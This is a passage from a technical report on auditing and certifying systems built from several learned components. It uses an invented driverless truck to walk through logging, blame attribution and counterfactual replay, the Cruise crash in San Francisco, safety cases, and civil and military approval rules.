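To measure how much harm a monitor prevents, testers have to act on its alarms. *Dual Stress* (2026) did this in simulation by rerunning 85 collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which avoided 82 of them. The researchers have not yet tested equally hard braking at times when no alarm has sounded, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing and how much from braking at all.

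## Records that let an auditor trace a failure to a component

Suppose no monitor reacts at the dusk crossing and the truck hits the person. An auditor then has to find out which of the eight learned components contributed, and how. A video of the road would show the collision, but not that the classifier's label had switched or that the tracker had started a new track. The auditor can learn of those changes only if the truck recorded them while driving.

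### What to record

The most useful record is a log of every interface that shows what each component sent, what the next one received, and when. The log should record both sides because a message can arrive late or get lost. It should also include confidence values, the version of each component, and the state of every monitor, including alarms that led to no action. To replay the event, the auditor also needs the original sensor data and a working copy of the software.

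All the clocks used to timestamp the records must agree. At 15 metres per second, a clock error of 0.1 seconds shifts a truck's recorded position by 1.5 metres. It can also reverse the apparent order of two events, so that a track seems to break before the label change that caused the break.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems calls this kind of recording "cognitive instrumentation". Engineers build tools into the system that record its sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers then display the data, change the test conditions and watch how the decisions change. The aim is to trace bad behaviour to its cause, which could be a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The guidebook warns that these tools add complexity, have high engineering costs and can produce more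 data than testers can handle. It also notes that few ready-made tools are available.

Images take up most of the storage. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the truck's eight components sends ten messages a second, and each message describes 50 objects using 100 bytes per object. The messages would take up about 11.5 gigabytes in an eight-hour day. One camera taking ten uncompressed colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels every second would produce about 518 gigabytes in the same time. The integrator could keep all the messages but save images only from the minutes around a collision or an alarm. It would then lose the images of any near miss that no monitor detected.

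Recording also takes processor time, which could delay the components. The integrator should therefore test the truck with recording on and leave it on in service, because the truck may behave differently without it. Some recording also needs a supplier's consent. The integrator can log the inputs and outputs of Supplier A's sealed classifier, but only Supplier A can add logging inside it, and it may refuse because that would reveal the design.

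### Why blame is hard to assign

The table shows part of an invented log of the dusk crossing. The motion predictor needs a track at least one second long to detect that someone is walking.

| Seconds since first detection | Distance to person | Label and confidence | Age of track | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 60 m | Person, 0.58 | 0 s | Stays at roadside |
| 0.6 | 51 m | Unknown, 0.55 | 0 s | Stays at roadside |
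| 1.3 | 40.5 m | Person, 0.61 | 0 s | Stays at roadside |
| 2.1 | 28.5 m | Unknown, 0.53 | 0 s | Stays at roadside |
| 3.1 | 13.5 m | Unknown, 0.57 | 1.0 s | Walks into the truck's path |

After the last forecast, the truck covers 7.5 m before its brakes act and hits the person at about 13 m/s. The error began in the classifier, and the tracker made it worse by discarding the person's history, though neither component broke its specification. The predictor, the planner and the monitors all failed to catch the error.

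Researchers have used two rules to assign blame when cooperating AI agents fail at a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that component.

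Under the first rule, Supplier A's classifier is at fault. Under the second, fault depends on what the integrator had required of the later components. If the integrator had required the tracker to keep an object's history when its label changes, the tracker would be at fault. An auditor who names one component should therefore also state which rule they applied, especially when the components belong to different firms.

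### Replaying the event with one output corrected

In a counterfactual replay, the auditor runs the recorded event again, replaces one component's output with the true value, and checks whether the harm disappears. For the invented log above, the results would be:

| Output corrected | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collision at about 13 metres per second |
| Classifier's labels | Truck stops 15 m short |
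| Tracker's tracks | Truck stops 15 m short |
| Both | Truck stops 15 m short |

With either correction, the track is one second old when the person is still 45 m away, and the truck needs only 30 m to stop. The collision therefore required both the changing labels and the tracker's rule. Supplier A and the tracker's owner can each truthfully say that a better version of the other's component would have prevented it.

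In other failures, by contrast, two faults would each cause a collision alone. Correcting only one would not prevent the collision, so an auditor who replaces one component at a time would wrongly clear both. The auditor then has to correct components in pairs, which takes 28 more replays for the truck, or in larger groups.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for AI agents, divides credit between interacting steps using the Shapley value, which averages the effect of each correction over every possible order of corrections. In the dusk crossing, whichever correction comes first prevents the collision. The classifier and the tracker each come first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. But if the truck had two faults that could each cause a collision alone, only the second correction would help, and each component would again get half. Because the Shapley value is the same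 whether the owner must repair one component or both, an auditor should also report the separate replays.

Correcting the output of a component late in the pipeline nearly always prevents the failure, so it doesn't show that the component was the cause. A perfect path from the planner would have avoided the collision whatever had gone wrong earlier. The auditor also has to check how each component performs when its inputs are correct. In this case, the classifier mislabeled usable images, while the predictor would have been correct if the track had been unbroken.

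The auditor should first replay the event with nothing changed, because the collision may not happen every time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this check in a test for AI agents. The test restores the exact state before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the replacement. If the truck collides in 80 of 100 unchanged replays and in 5 of 100 with correct labels, correcting the labels lowers the collision rate by 75 percentage points. Without the unchanged replays, the auditor might assume that the collision always happens and put the reduction at 95 points.

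Canale and Soulis could restore every state exactly because their agents worked in a simulated office. Restaging the truck's crossing on a test track would be much less exact. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that testers may be unable to reproduce the exact inputs to a model, and that very small differences can change its output. Replaying the truck's recorded images avoids this problem, but only until the corrected truck brakes. After that, the truck would have seen the road from different positions, so the auditor needs a simulator and has to assume how the person would have reacted.

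### How well people and models find the cause

Most evidence on tracing failures through several models comes from systems of language-model agents that divide up a task and exchange written messages. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 such systems. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying which agent and which step caused each failure, and were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

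The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The models identified the responsible agent most often, in 53.5 per cent of cases, when they read the whole log at once. They identified the step most often when they read one step at a time, but in only 14.2 per cent of cases. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. The methods were better at identifying which agent in a system caused the most failures, so a fleet owner might learn more from many incidents than from one.

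Recording what each agent received makes it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen and colleagues studied 220 failures with a tool that could search the full log, including these inputs. It found the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the inputs, it found the right step in 19 per cent. With the full log and the ability to rerun parts of the system, it found the right step in 33 per cent.

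Newer results are harder to interpret because they depend on how researchers chose the correct answer. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of every failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models have nearly mastered its single-agent runs. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the collection contains cues that can reveal the answer without comparing steps. An integrator that trained a diagnostic tool on artificial faults could have the same problem.

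Human judgments about which step caused a failure also have limits. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical step in each failed run. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many data sets assume one clear root cause, although several studies argue that labelling a single step often makes little sense. It also finds that the position of the labelled step can distort scores. According to Canale and Soulis, always naming the last step is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing tests.

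Canale and Soulis avoid such labels by scoring whether a proposed correction works. They gave 13 recent models 62 recurring agent failures and let each model change one action per run. The best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points more than replaying the original action did. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A correction that works may not identify the earliest cause, as with the truck's tracker.

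These percentages do not carry over directly to vehicles. Language agents usually act in turn and write messages that people can read, while the truck's components run at the same time and exchange mostly numbers. In the four seconds of the dusk crossing, eight components sending ten outputs a second would produce 320 outputs, more than twice as many as in the longest logs Zhang and colleagues tested. The truck is easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can often work out afterwards where the person was, whereas experts may disagree about what a language agent should have written. *Fine-MFA* (2026) comes closer to perception and control, with 270 failed runs by agents that use images. In 163 of them the agent was embodied, meaning it acted in a physical or simulated space.

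### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published a redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through that analysis with those in a law firm's report. The table gives the main events.

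| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan cross, but the planner does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It detects something in the lane and starts to brake and steer |
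| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds make the software stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the car dragging the woman. The dragging resulted from a chain of wrong inferences. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used by the collision detector picked up only her raised leg. The tracker therefore estimated her position poorly, and the collision detector used that estimate to determine which part of the car had hit her. It identified the side instead of the front, so the car was set to stop in the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop and stay where it was.

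The car was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the car's position and kept driving. Exponent calls the side-impact decision the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. By its account, correcting either one should have prevented the drag, so the labels do not reflect a difference in effect. Replaying the event twice, with a different one corrected each time, would test this.

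Correcting the Cruise car's label for the woman would not have changed what the car did after the impact, because its collision detector treated any object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, the changing labels were central. An auditor who saw both logs might suspect the classifier in each case, but the wrong label did not cause the Cruise car to drag the woman.

Exponent writes that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with the woman, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it. Koopman objects that the software had tracked her until the Nissan hit her a few feet away, and then in effect stopped taking her into account. Exponent's own calculation supports Koopman. The car would have avoided the impact if it had braked 0.78 seconds beforehand, 2.1 seconds after the Nissan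 hit her, so a car that braked in response to the Nissan's collision would have had time to stop.

Exponent could reach these findings because the car had recorded its perception, predictions and plans. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise studying the recordings frame by frame in the company's viewing software, and interviewed the people who had built the system. A video that the car sent to its remote assistants three minutes after the crash did not show the dragging, and neither did a video that Cruise showed journalists. An auditor therefore needs the original recordings, from before the first sign of danger until the vehicle's final stop. Koopman found no mention of a methodical process at Cruise for preserving evidence such as the car's configuration and communication logs.

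### Trade secrets and sealed components

The public version of Exponent's analysis leaves out the car's software version, some of the inputs to the collision detector and several pages about what the car did after the impact. Outside readers can follow the causal explanation but can't check every step. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company commissioned them while trying to regain public trust. An authority could protect trade secrets without relying on the builder's choice of expert by appointing the examiner and giving that person full access under a duty of confidentiality.

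When a component is sealed, the auditor needs the consent of a second firm, its supplier. An auditor can establish from the logs alone that Supplier A's classifier gave a wrong label. With a working copy of version 2.0, the auditor can also feed it the recorded images, change the lighting or the person's coat, and see when the label changes, all without access to the model's parameters. Explaining why the model has that weakness may require its training data, which Supplier A does not disclose. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends data cards, which summarise where training data came from and how developers processed them. The auditor could learn from such a card whether the images included people at dusk, without Supplier A handing over the images.

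The integrator would do best to settle what the supplier must provide to auditors when it buys the component, whatever the law requires a vehicle to log. After a collision, the supplier has a reason to refuse, and it may no longer have the version that was in the vehicle. The purchase contract could require that the component output confidence values, and that the supplier keep a working copy of every released version and let an independent auditor inspect the training data in private.

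Explanation methods can highlight the parts of an image that most affected a label, but the same guidebook says only that they "can sometimes" give insight into when and why a system fails. The guidebook on autonomous systems gives an example of what they might reveal: a vision component that makes a car stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. If the method highlighted a stop sign, the auditor still couldn't tell whether the model had used its colour or its shape. To find out, the auditor would have to test the model on a red sign of another shape and an octagonal sign of another colour.

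For the dusk crossing, such a method might show that the classifier confused a dark coat with the hedge behind it, but it could not explain why the truck kept its speed, because the tracker's rule for handling changed labels is outside the classifier.

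## The safety case and the civil rules it must meet

An auditor can use logs to explain a collision after it happens. Before the truck carries its first load, the integrator has to convince an authority that such a collision is unlikely enough. Integrators usually do this with a safety case, which combines the hazard analysis, test results, proofs and monitors in one argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

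*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. An argument is the reason for accepting a claim based on evidence or other claims. The builder starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

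Many engineers draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. Paterson and colleagues explain that the notation calls a claim a "goal", a piece of evidence a "solution" and the reason for splitting a claim a "strategy". Other boxes state the assumptions and context, because a claim may be true on one road but not on another.

A small safety case for the truck might start with the claim that it hits a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours on its approved roads, by day and at dusk. The argument is that the truck has few hazardous encounters with pedestrians, detects the person in nearly all of them, and then stops. The table lists the claims this argument needs. All the details are invented.

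| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Encounter claim: the truck meets at most 0.1 hazardous encounters per hour | Records from crewed trucks on the same roads |
| Detection claim: both detectors miss the person in at most one encounter in a million | 3,000 staged encounters in each of ten conditions without a miss, and the assumption that misses are independent within each condition |
| Component claims: each of the other six learned components meets its own requirement | Six test reports |
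| Combination claim: if the components meet their requirements and a detector reports the person, the truck stops in time | Hazard analysis, contracts, and tests of the components running together |

The detection claim uses up the whole allowance, so the combination claim would have to hold without exception unless the integrator tightened the limit on missed detections.

### The step from the components to the system

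Someone writing a safety case could easily omit the combination claim by listing eight components, attaching a test report to each and concluding that the truck is safe. In the dusk crossing, every component had passed its own test. If those tests were the only requirements, the combination claim was false even though every component claim was true.

According to Lee and colleagues, engineers have traditionally split a claim about a system into claims about its components, processes and operating conditions, and supported these with design checks and proofs. This works when the components are predictable and well understood. With ordinary software, an engineer can try to show that the component specifications together imply the system requirement. A learned component has no complete specification, so the integrator needs separate evidence that the components together meet the system requirement.

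As a rough example, suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that each of the eight components meets its requirement, and so at least 1 − 8 × 0.05 = 60 per cent confident that all eight do. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident in the combination claim, the minimum confidence in the whole argument falls to 40 per cent. Raising confidence in one component to 99 per cent would add four percentage points to that minimum, while raising confidence in the combination claim to 95 per cent would add 15. An integrator who can afford one more round of testing should therefore probably test the combination.

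### Argument patterns and modular cases

AMLAS, the York procedure for assuring one learned component, provides an argument pattern for each of its six stages. The first two stages set the requirements, the next three cover the data, training and verification of the model, and the last covers its deployment in the larger system. Each pattern has blanks for the details, so an engineer might complete "{component} meets {requirement} in {environment}" for the camera detector. Paterson and colleagues note that patterns save work and spread good practice, but that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

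The deployment stage comes closest to the combination claim because engineers must show that the component still meets the system's safety requirements after installation, but they do this for one component at a time. For the truck, they would produce eight safety cases, each treating the other seven components as part of the surroundings. If the predictor's case assumes tracks computed from version 4.1 of the camera detector, that case no longer holds once version 4.2 replaces it.

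A modular safety case is a way to manage such links. Each component's argument goes in its own module, and can rely on claims supported in other modules. Supplier A could publish the claim its classifier meets and the conditions under which that claim holds, but show the supporting evidence only to an assessor. When the tracker changes, the assessor rereads the tracker's module and the modules that rely on it.

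The integrator still has to check that the conditions in each supplier's claim match those in the safety case. Suppose Supplier A claims that its classifier labels people correctly in good light on paved roads. If the truck's safety case requires correct labels at dusk on unpaved roads, the supplier's claim may be true and still not support it. The combination claim also needs a module and an owner, and only the integrator has access to all the parts.

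### Updating confidence during use

A safety case can become wrong after approval, for example if a depot moves or people start crossing at a new place. Builders following UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, therefore define safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person detector whose indicator trips after five missed detections in a row. Those five misses might hardly change the average detection rate over the same period.

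Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn these indicators into numbers. They divide the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r observations in favour and s against,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not be good enough.

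In use, a monitor checks in each image what share of the nearby cones the detector has missed. Belief in the claim rises over a period without violations, but changes to disbelief as soon as one occurs. This deliberately departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which one more miss would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.62 to 95.58 per cent. Because the method reacts so quickly, its result no longer estimates how often the detector fails and is more useful as a prompt for review.

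The demonstration ran in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. On a real truck, a missed person goes unnoticed unless another sensor or a later review finds them. The method also assumes that successive periods are independent, although a truck may spend many of them in the same fog.

The most important choice in a bundle is which claims get indicators. If the integrator monitored only the classifier's error rate, confidence would rise with every uneventful hour until the collision at dusk. An indicator for the combination claim could count how often a track restarts while a detector still picks up something in the same place. The truck could compute this on the road without the true label.

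### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, has objected that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and dismiss evidence against it. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her objection. Leaking fuel caught fire and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft type had a recent safety case. A public inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the safety case had failed to identify the danger, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

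The truck's integrator would face a stronger version of the same temptation, because eight favourable test reports look like a lot of evidence and each component's owner can reasonably believe that any remaining problem is someone else's.

Supporters of safety cases reply that reviewers should try to break the argument. They look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim could be false or a piece of evidence worthless. For the truck, a reviewer might write down these three:

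- The people in the staged encounters all wore reflective vests.
- Dark clothing can hide a person from the camera and the lidar at once.
- The classifier's label may change while a person is crossing.

The integrator could answer the vest problem with new tests. Dark clothing casts doubt on the detection claim's assumption that the detectors are independent, so more tests of each detector alone would not resolve it. The changing label shows that the combination claim is false, so the integrator would have to change the tracker. The safety case then records every defeater with its answer, so an assessor can see which doubts the builder considered.

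This reply is partly persuasive, but reviewers can list only the doubts they think of. Hazard analysis and incident records from other fleets can supply others, and reviewers who built none of the components have less reason to overlook a doubt. Herd and Heinemann also point out that a defeater in the usual qualitative form either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, so someone still has to judge how much weight a partial answer deserves.

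### What the authorities approve

Whether anyone checks the combination claim depends on the rules for the product. The table compares four sets of civil rules.

| Product | What receives approval | Who answers for the combination | What the rules ask builders to record | What forces a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The aircraft, engine or propeller, and some equipment separately | The holder of the design approval | Under EASA's guidance, data for safety monitoring and accident investigation | A major design change; a new computer for the model requires an impact analysis |
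| Road vehicles under UN rules | A type of vehicle with its automated driving system | The vehicle manufacturer | Events such as activation, requests to take over and collisions | An update that affects an approved function |
| Machinery in the EU | A safety component sold separately, or the system built into a machine | The manufacturer of the machine | Data on safety-related decisions for one year, and software versions for five | A modification that creates a hazard or increases a risk |
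| Medical devices in the US | A device for a stated use | The device manufacturer | Complaints, and reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it |

Under each set of rules, the manufacturer of the finished product is accountable to the authority, even if it bought every model from someone else. The rules differ more in how closely someone must examine the links between the models.

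### Aviation

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the two main regulators. The European agency, EASA, writes general guidance before it approves applications, while the US agency, the FAA, starts from individual applications and learns from them. EASA will at first accept only models that learned offline from labelled examples, and only in functions below Levels A and B, the two strictest. It does not relax its requirements for a learned component because it is a small part of a larger system, so an applicant with eight such components cannot claim less scrutiny for each on that ground.

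A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is writing a standard called ED-324 or ARP6983. It adds a second V to the V-model, so that one V covers the data and training and the other covers installing the trained model in the aircraft. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed this W-shaped process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) extended it to integration and to dividing assurance levels between a network and the components around it. In its example, a network detects other aircraft and passes its results to a conventional tracker, so only one component is learned.

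The draft standard applies to a "machine-learning constituent", which The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines as a bounded collection of hardware or software items, at least one containing a learned model. An applicant could therefore draw the boundary around one model or several. If the truck were an aircraft, its integrator could put the classifier, tracker and predictor in one constituent and verify them together under the new process. If each were a separate constituent, the system-level safety assessment would have to cover the links between them, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that assessment remains largely unchanged. Separate constituents would be easier to organise when the parts come from different firms, but they would leave the dusk crossing to a process designed for conventional parts.

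Measuring how much of the software the tests have run would help little. Every neuron in a network contributes to every answer, so a single test can produce 100 per cent coverage.

The FAA's own reservation is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to measure properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. These requirements are useful for a single model, but they do not cover how the next model will handle that model's errors. Agogino and colleagues list integration into the larger system among the evidence that certification needs, but do not specify how much evidence is enough.

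The standard is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) at that time gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases are due in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D and only frozen models, which do not learn in service.

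EASA's binding rules are at an earlier stage. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, but had not yet published its responses in September. That proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA extended its non-binding guidance to advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

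### Road vehicles

Locherer and colleagues note that UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both require a safety case, which they call an assurance argument. UL 4600 covers the complete autonomous vehicle. It lists topics that the builder's argument must address and an independent assessor must check, but it sets no minimum accuracy. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers the AI inside a car and how engineers derive its requirements from those of the vehicle. A builder that followed both would have to argue that the components and the whole vehicle are safe. But the standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and neither gives a formula for combining several models' errors.

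An older car standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into, provided the supplier writes down what it assumes about that vehicle. The car maker then has to confirm the assumptions. For Supplier A's classifier, these might include camera height, lighting and what the tracker does when a label changes.

National authorities grant approval under UN rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept and tests the vehicle before approving the vehicle type with the system installed. A recorder must store when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. An investigator could use these records to establish whether the driver or the system was in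 control, but they would not show that a classifier had changed its label.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to have an audited process for judging whether a software update affects an approved function. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority. The manufacturer makes the first judgement itself, so an integrator that believed detector 4.2 was simply more accurate might not report the update.

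The truck has no driver, so the closest match is the European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which cover goods vehicles on fixed routes between hubs. A UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026. It would require a safety case, tests, monitoring in service and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. The United States does not require such approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards, as it did with Waymo's school-bus failures.

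### Machinery

A version of the truck that never left the depot yard would probably count as machinery under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority, to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. Locherer and colleagues point out that neither this regulation nor the EU's AI Act defines "self-evolving". A model frozen after training does not evolve in use, but they treat learned safety components as covered, and a cautious manufacturer would do the same.

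The manufacturer can choose one of three routes. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer checks that later units match the sample. Alternatively, the notified body can assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or examine a single machine.

The regulation's list of products has a gap that affects bundles. The list covers learned safety components sold on their own, and machines with built-in learned safety systems that are not sold separately. If every learned safety component in a machine had already passed its own assessment and gone on sale, the list would not appear to require a notified body to examine them together. The manufacturer would still have to assess the risks of the complete machine, but could be the only one to check the combination claim.

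The AI Act adds duties for products like these, including data governance, technical documentation and automatic logs. It lets a notified body demand access to the training data and the model. It also treats the machine's manufacturer as the provider of the AI system, and requires component suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give. Such an agreement would help an integrator that had only a test report from Supplier A. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to safety components from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. Cars and aircraft fall outside these direct duties, and their own regulators have to write similar requirements into sector rules.

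A sound assessment requires more than access to documents. Locherer and colleagues report that notified bodies have no accepted systematic method for assessing systems that contain AI, and mention a possible shortage of qualified bodies.

### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated use, regardless of how many algorithms the device contains. Under its 2020 guidance on products with several functions, if only some functions need review, the manufacturer must show how the others could affect the safety and effectiveness of the functions under review. For example, if an unreviewed program sharpened an X-ray before a reviewed one searched it for fractures, the FDA could ask how the sharpening affected the search.

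This works when one manufacturer sells the whole chain. But a hospital may also buy an image-quality checker, a detector and a measuring tool from three firms and connect them itself. Each product could be authorised for its own use even though no manufacturer has submitted evidence about the three together.

The FDA has gone further than the other regulators on updates. A predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022, lets a manufacturer get changes approved in advance. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. A version that follows the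 plan needs no new submission, but the plan does not cover a version that fails its tests or changes the device's intended use.

If the truck's authority had accepted such a plan for the camera detector, and the plan had required only a lower miss rate, version 4.2 would have passed with its 6.8 m error. Under the FDA's guidance, manufacturers should consider how a change to one function affects the device's other functions and hardware. For the truck, this would mean testing each new detector with the current tracker and predictor. If all eight components had separate plans, the integrator would also have to decide which updates may be installed together, since each plan's tests would cover only the versions named in it.

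The AI Act allows something similar for systems that keep learning, because changes the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Aviation has no settled equivalent. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, speaking on a panel, called safe updating "the next big question" and hoped for periodic updates without full recertification.

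### Which learned functions have approval

Medicine has by far the longest record. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them in its moderate-risk class. One of the earliest, IDx-DR, is itself built from several components. The agency authorised it in April 2018 to examine photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and give a result without a specialist's review. One algorithm checks image quality, several detectors look for different kinds of damage, and a separately trained model combines their outputs.

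The evidence for IDx-DR came from testing the whole system. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of those without. These figures include the effects of any errors the detectors shared and of how the final model handled them, so the trial was direct evidence for the combination claim.

Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157 in December 2021 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Its perception system almost certainly includes learned components, but the approval covers the vehicle's behaviour and does not assign those components their own criticality level.

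Aviation publishes its safety levels, and its record with machine learning is modest. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved the means of compliance, an agreement on the evidence Collins must supply. This is a step short of certifying the equipment. Being a small part of a larger program did not reduce the requirements on the network.

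Daedalean aimed higher, at Level C, with a camera system called PilotEye that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025), US and European regulators had completed two of four audits by June 2025, and the company expected certification by the end of the year. In October 2025 AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, described PilotEye as still undergoing certification. EASA's initial policy excludes learned components at Levels A and B, and the committee writing ED-324 has not agreed on any guidance for those levels.

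Companies are already planning aircraft with several learned functions. Durand told the panel that Joby's autonomy software uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. The software uses conventional methods for everything else, so there are fewer links between learned components to justify.

IDx-DR is the nearest precedent for the truck, but its approval depended on a target that a trial could test. The FDA accepted a device that missed about one in eight patients with the disease, and a trial of 900 patients was enough to measure that rate. The truck must not hit a person in more than one in a million hazardous encounters, and testing that directly would take 3 million encounters.

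## Approving weapons that contain several learned components

The makers of IDx-DR could test it on patients much like those it would later examine. An armed force can't test most weapons in conditions so close to those of use, because it can't stage a realistic war, and the enemy may have changed its equipment and tactics to defeat the weapon. The hypothetical supply truck is unarmed, so it would skip the reviews that apply only to weapons, but it remains a useful example because an army would put it through much of the same approval process.

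### How military approval differs

An adversary can choose the conditions in which a system has to work, whereas civil safety engineers usually treat failures as chance events. In the earlier dust example, both detectors missed the person in only one encounter in 10,000 because dust was rare. If an opponent could make every encounter happen in dust, both would miss in one encounter in 100, even though neither model had changed. An assessor therefore needs the error rate in the worst conditions an opponent could create, rather than the average over ordinary conditions.

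Realistic data are scarce. An armed force may have few recordings of a rival's latest equipment, and the rival has every reason to prevent it from getting more. If a recognition model makes no errors on 200 independent recordings, an assessor can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate on such recordings is at most 1.5 per cent. Simulated recordings would enlarge the test set, but their makers have to guess what the equipment looks like.

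Secrecy limits who can check a weapon. Two suppliers may each be allowed to see only the data for their own component, so neither can discover that both models fail in the same conditions. University researchers found faults in Apollo's software by running it themselves, which they could not do with a classified weapon's software.

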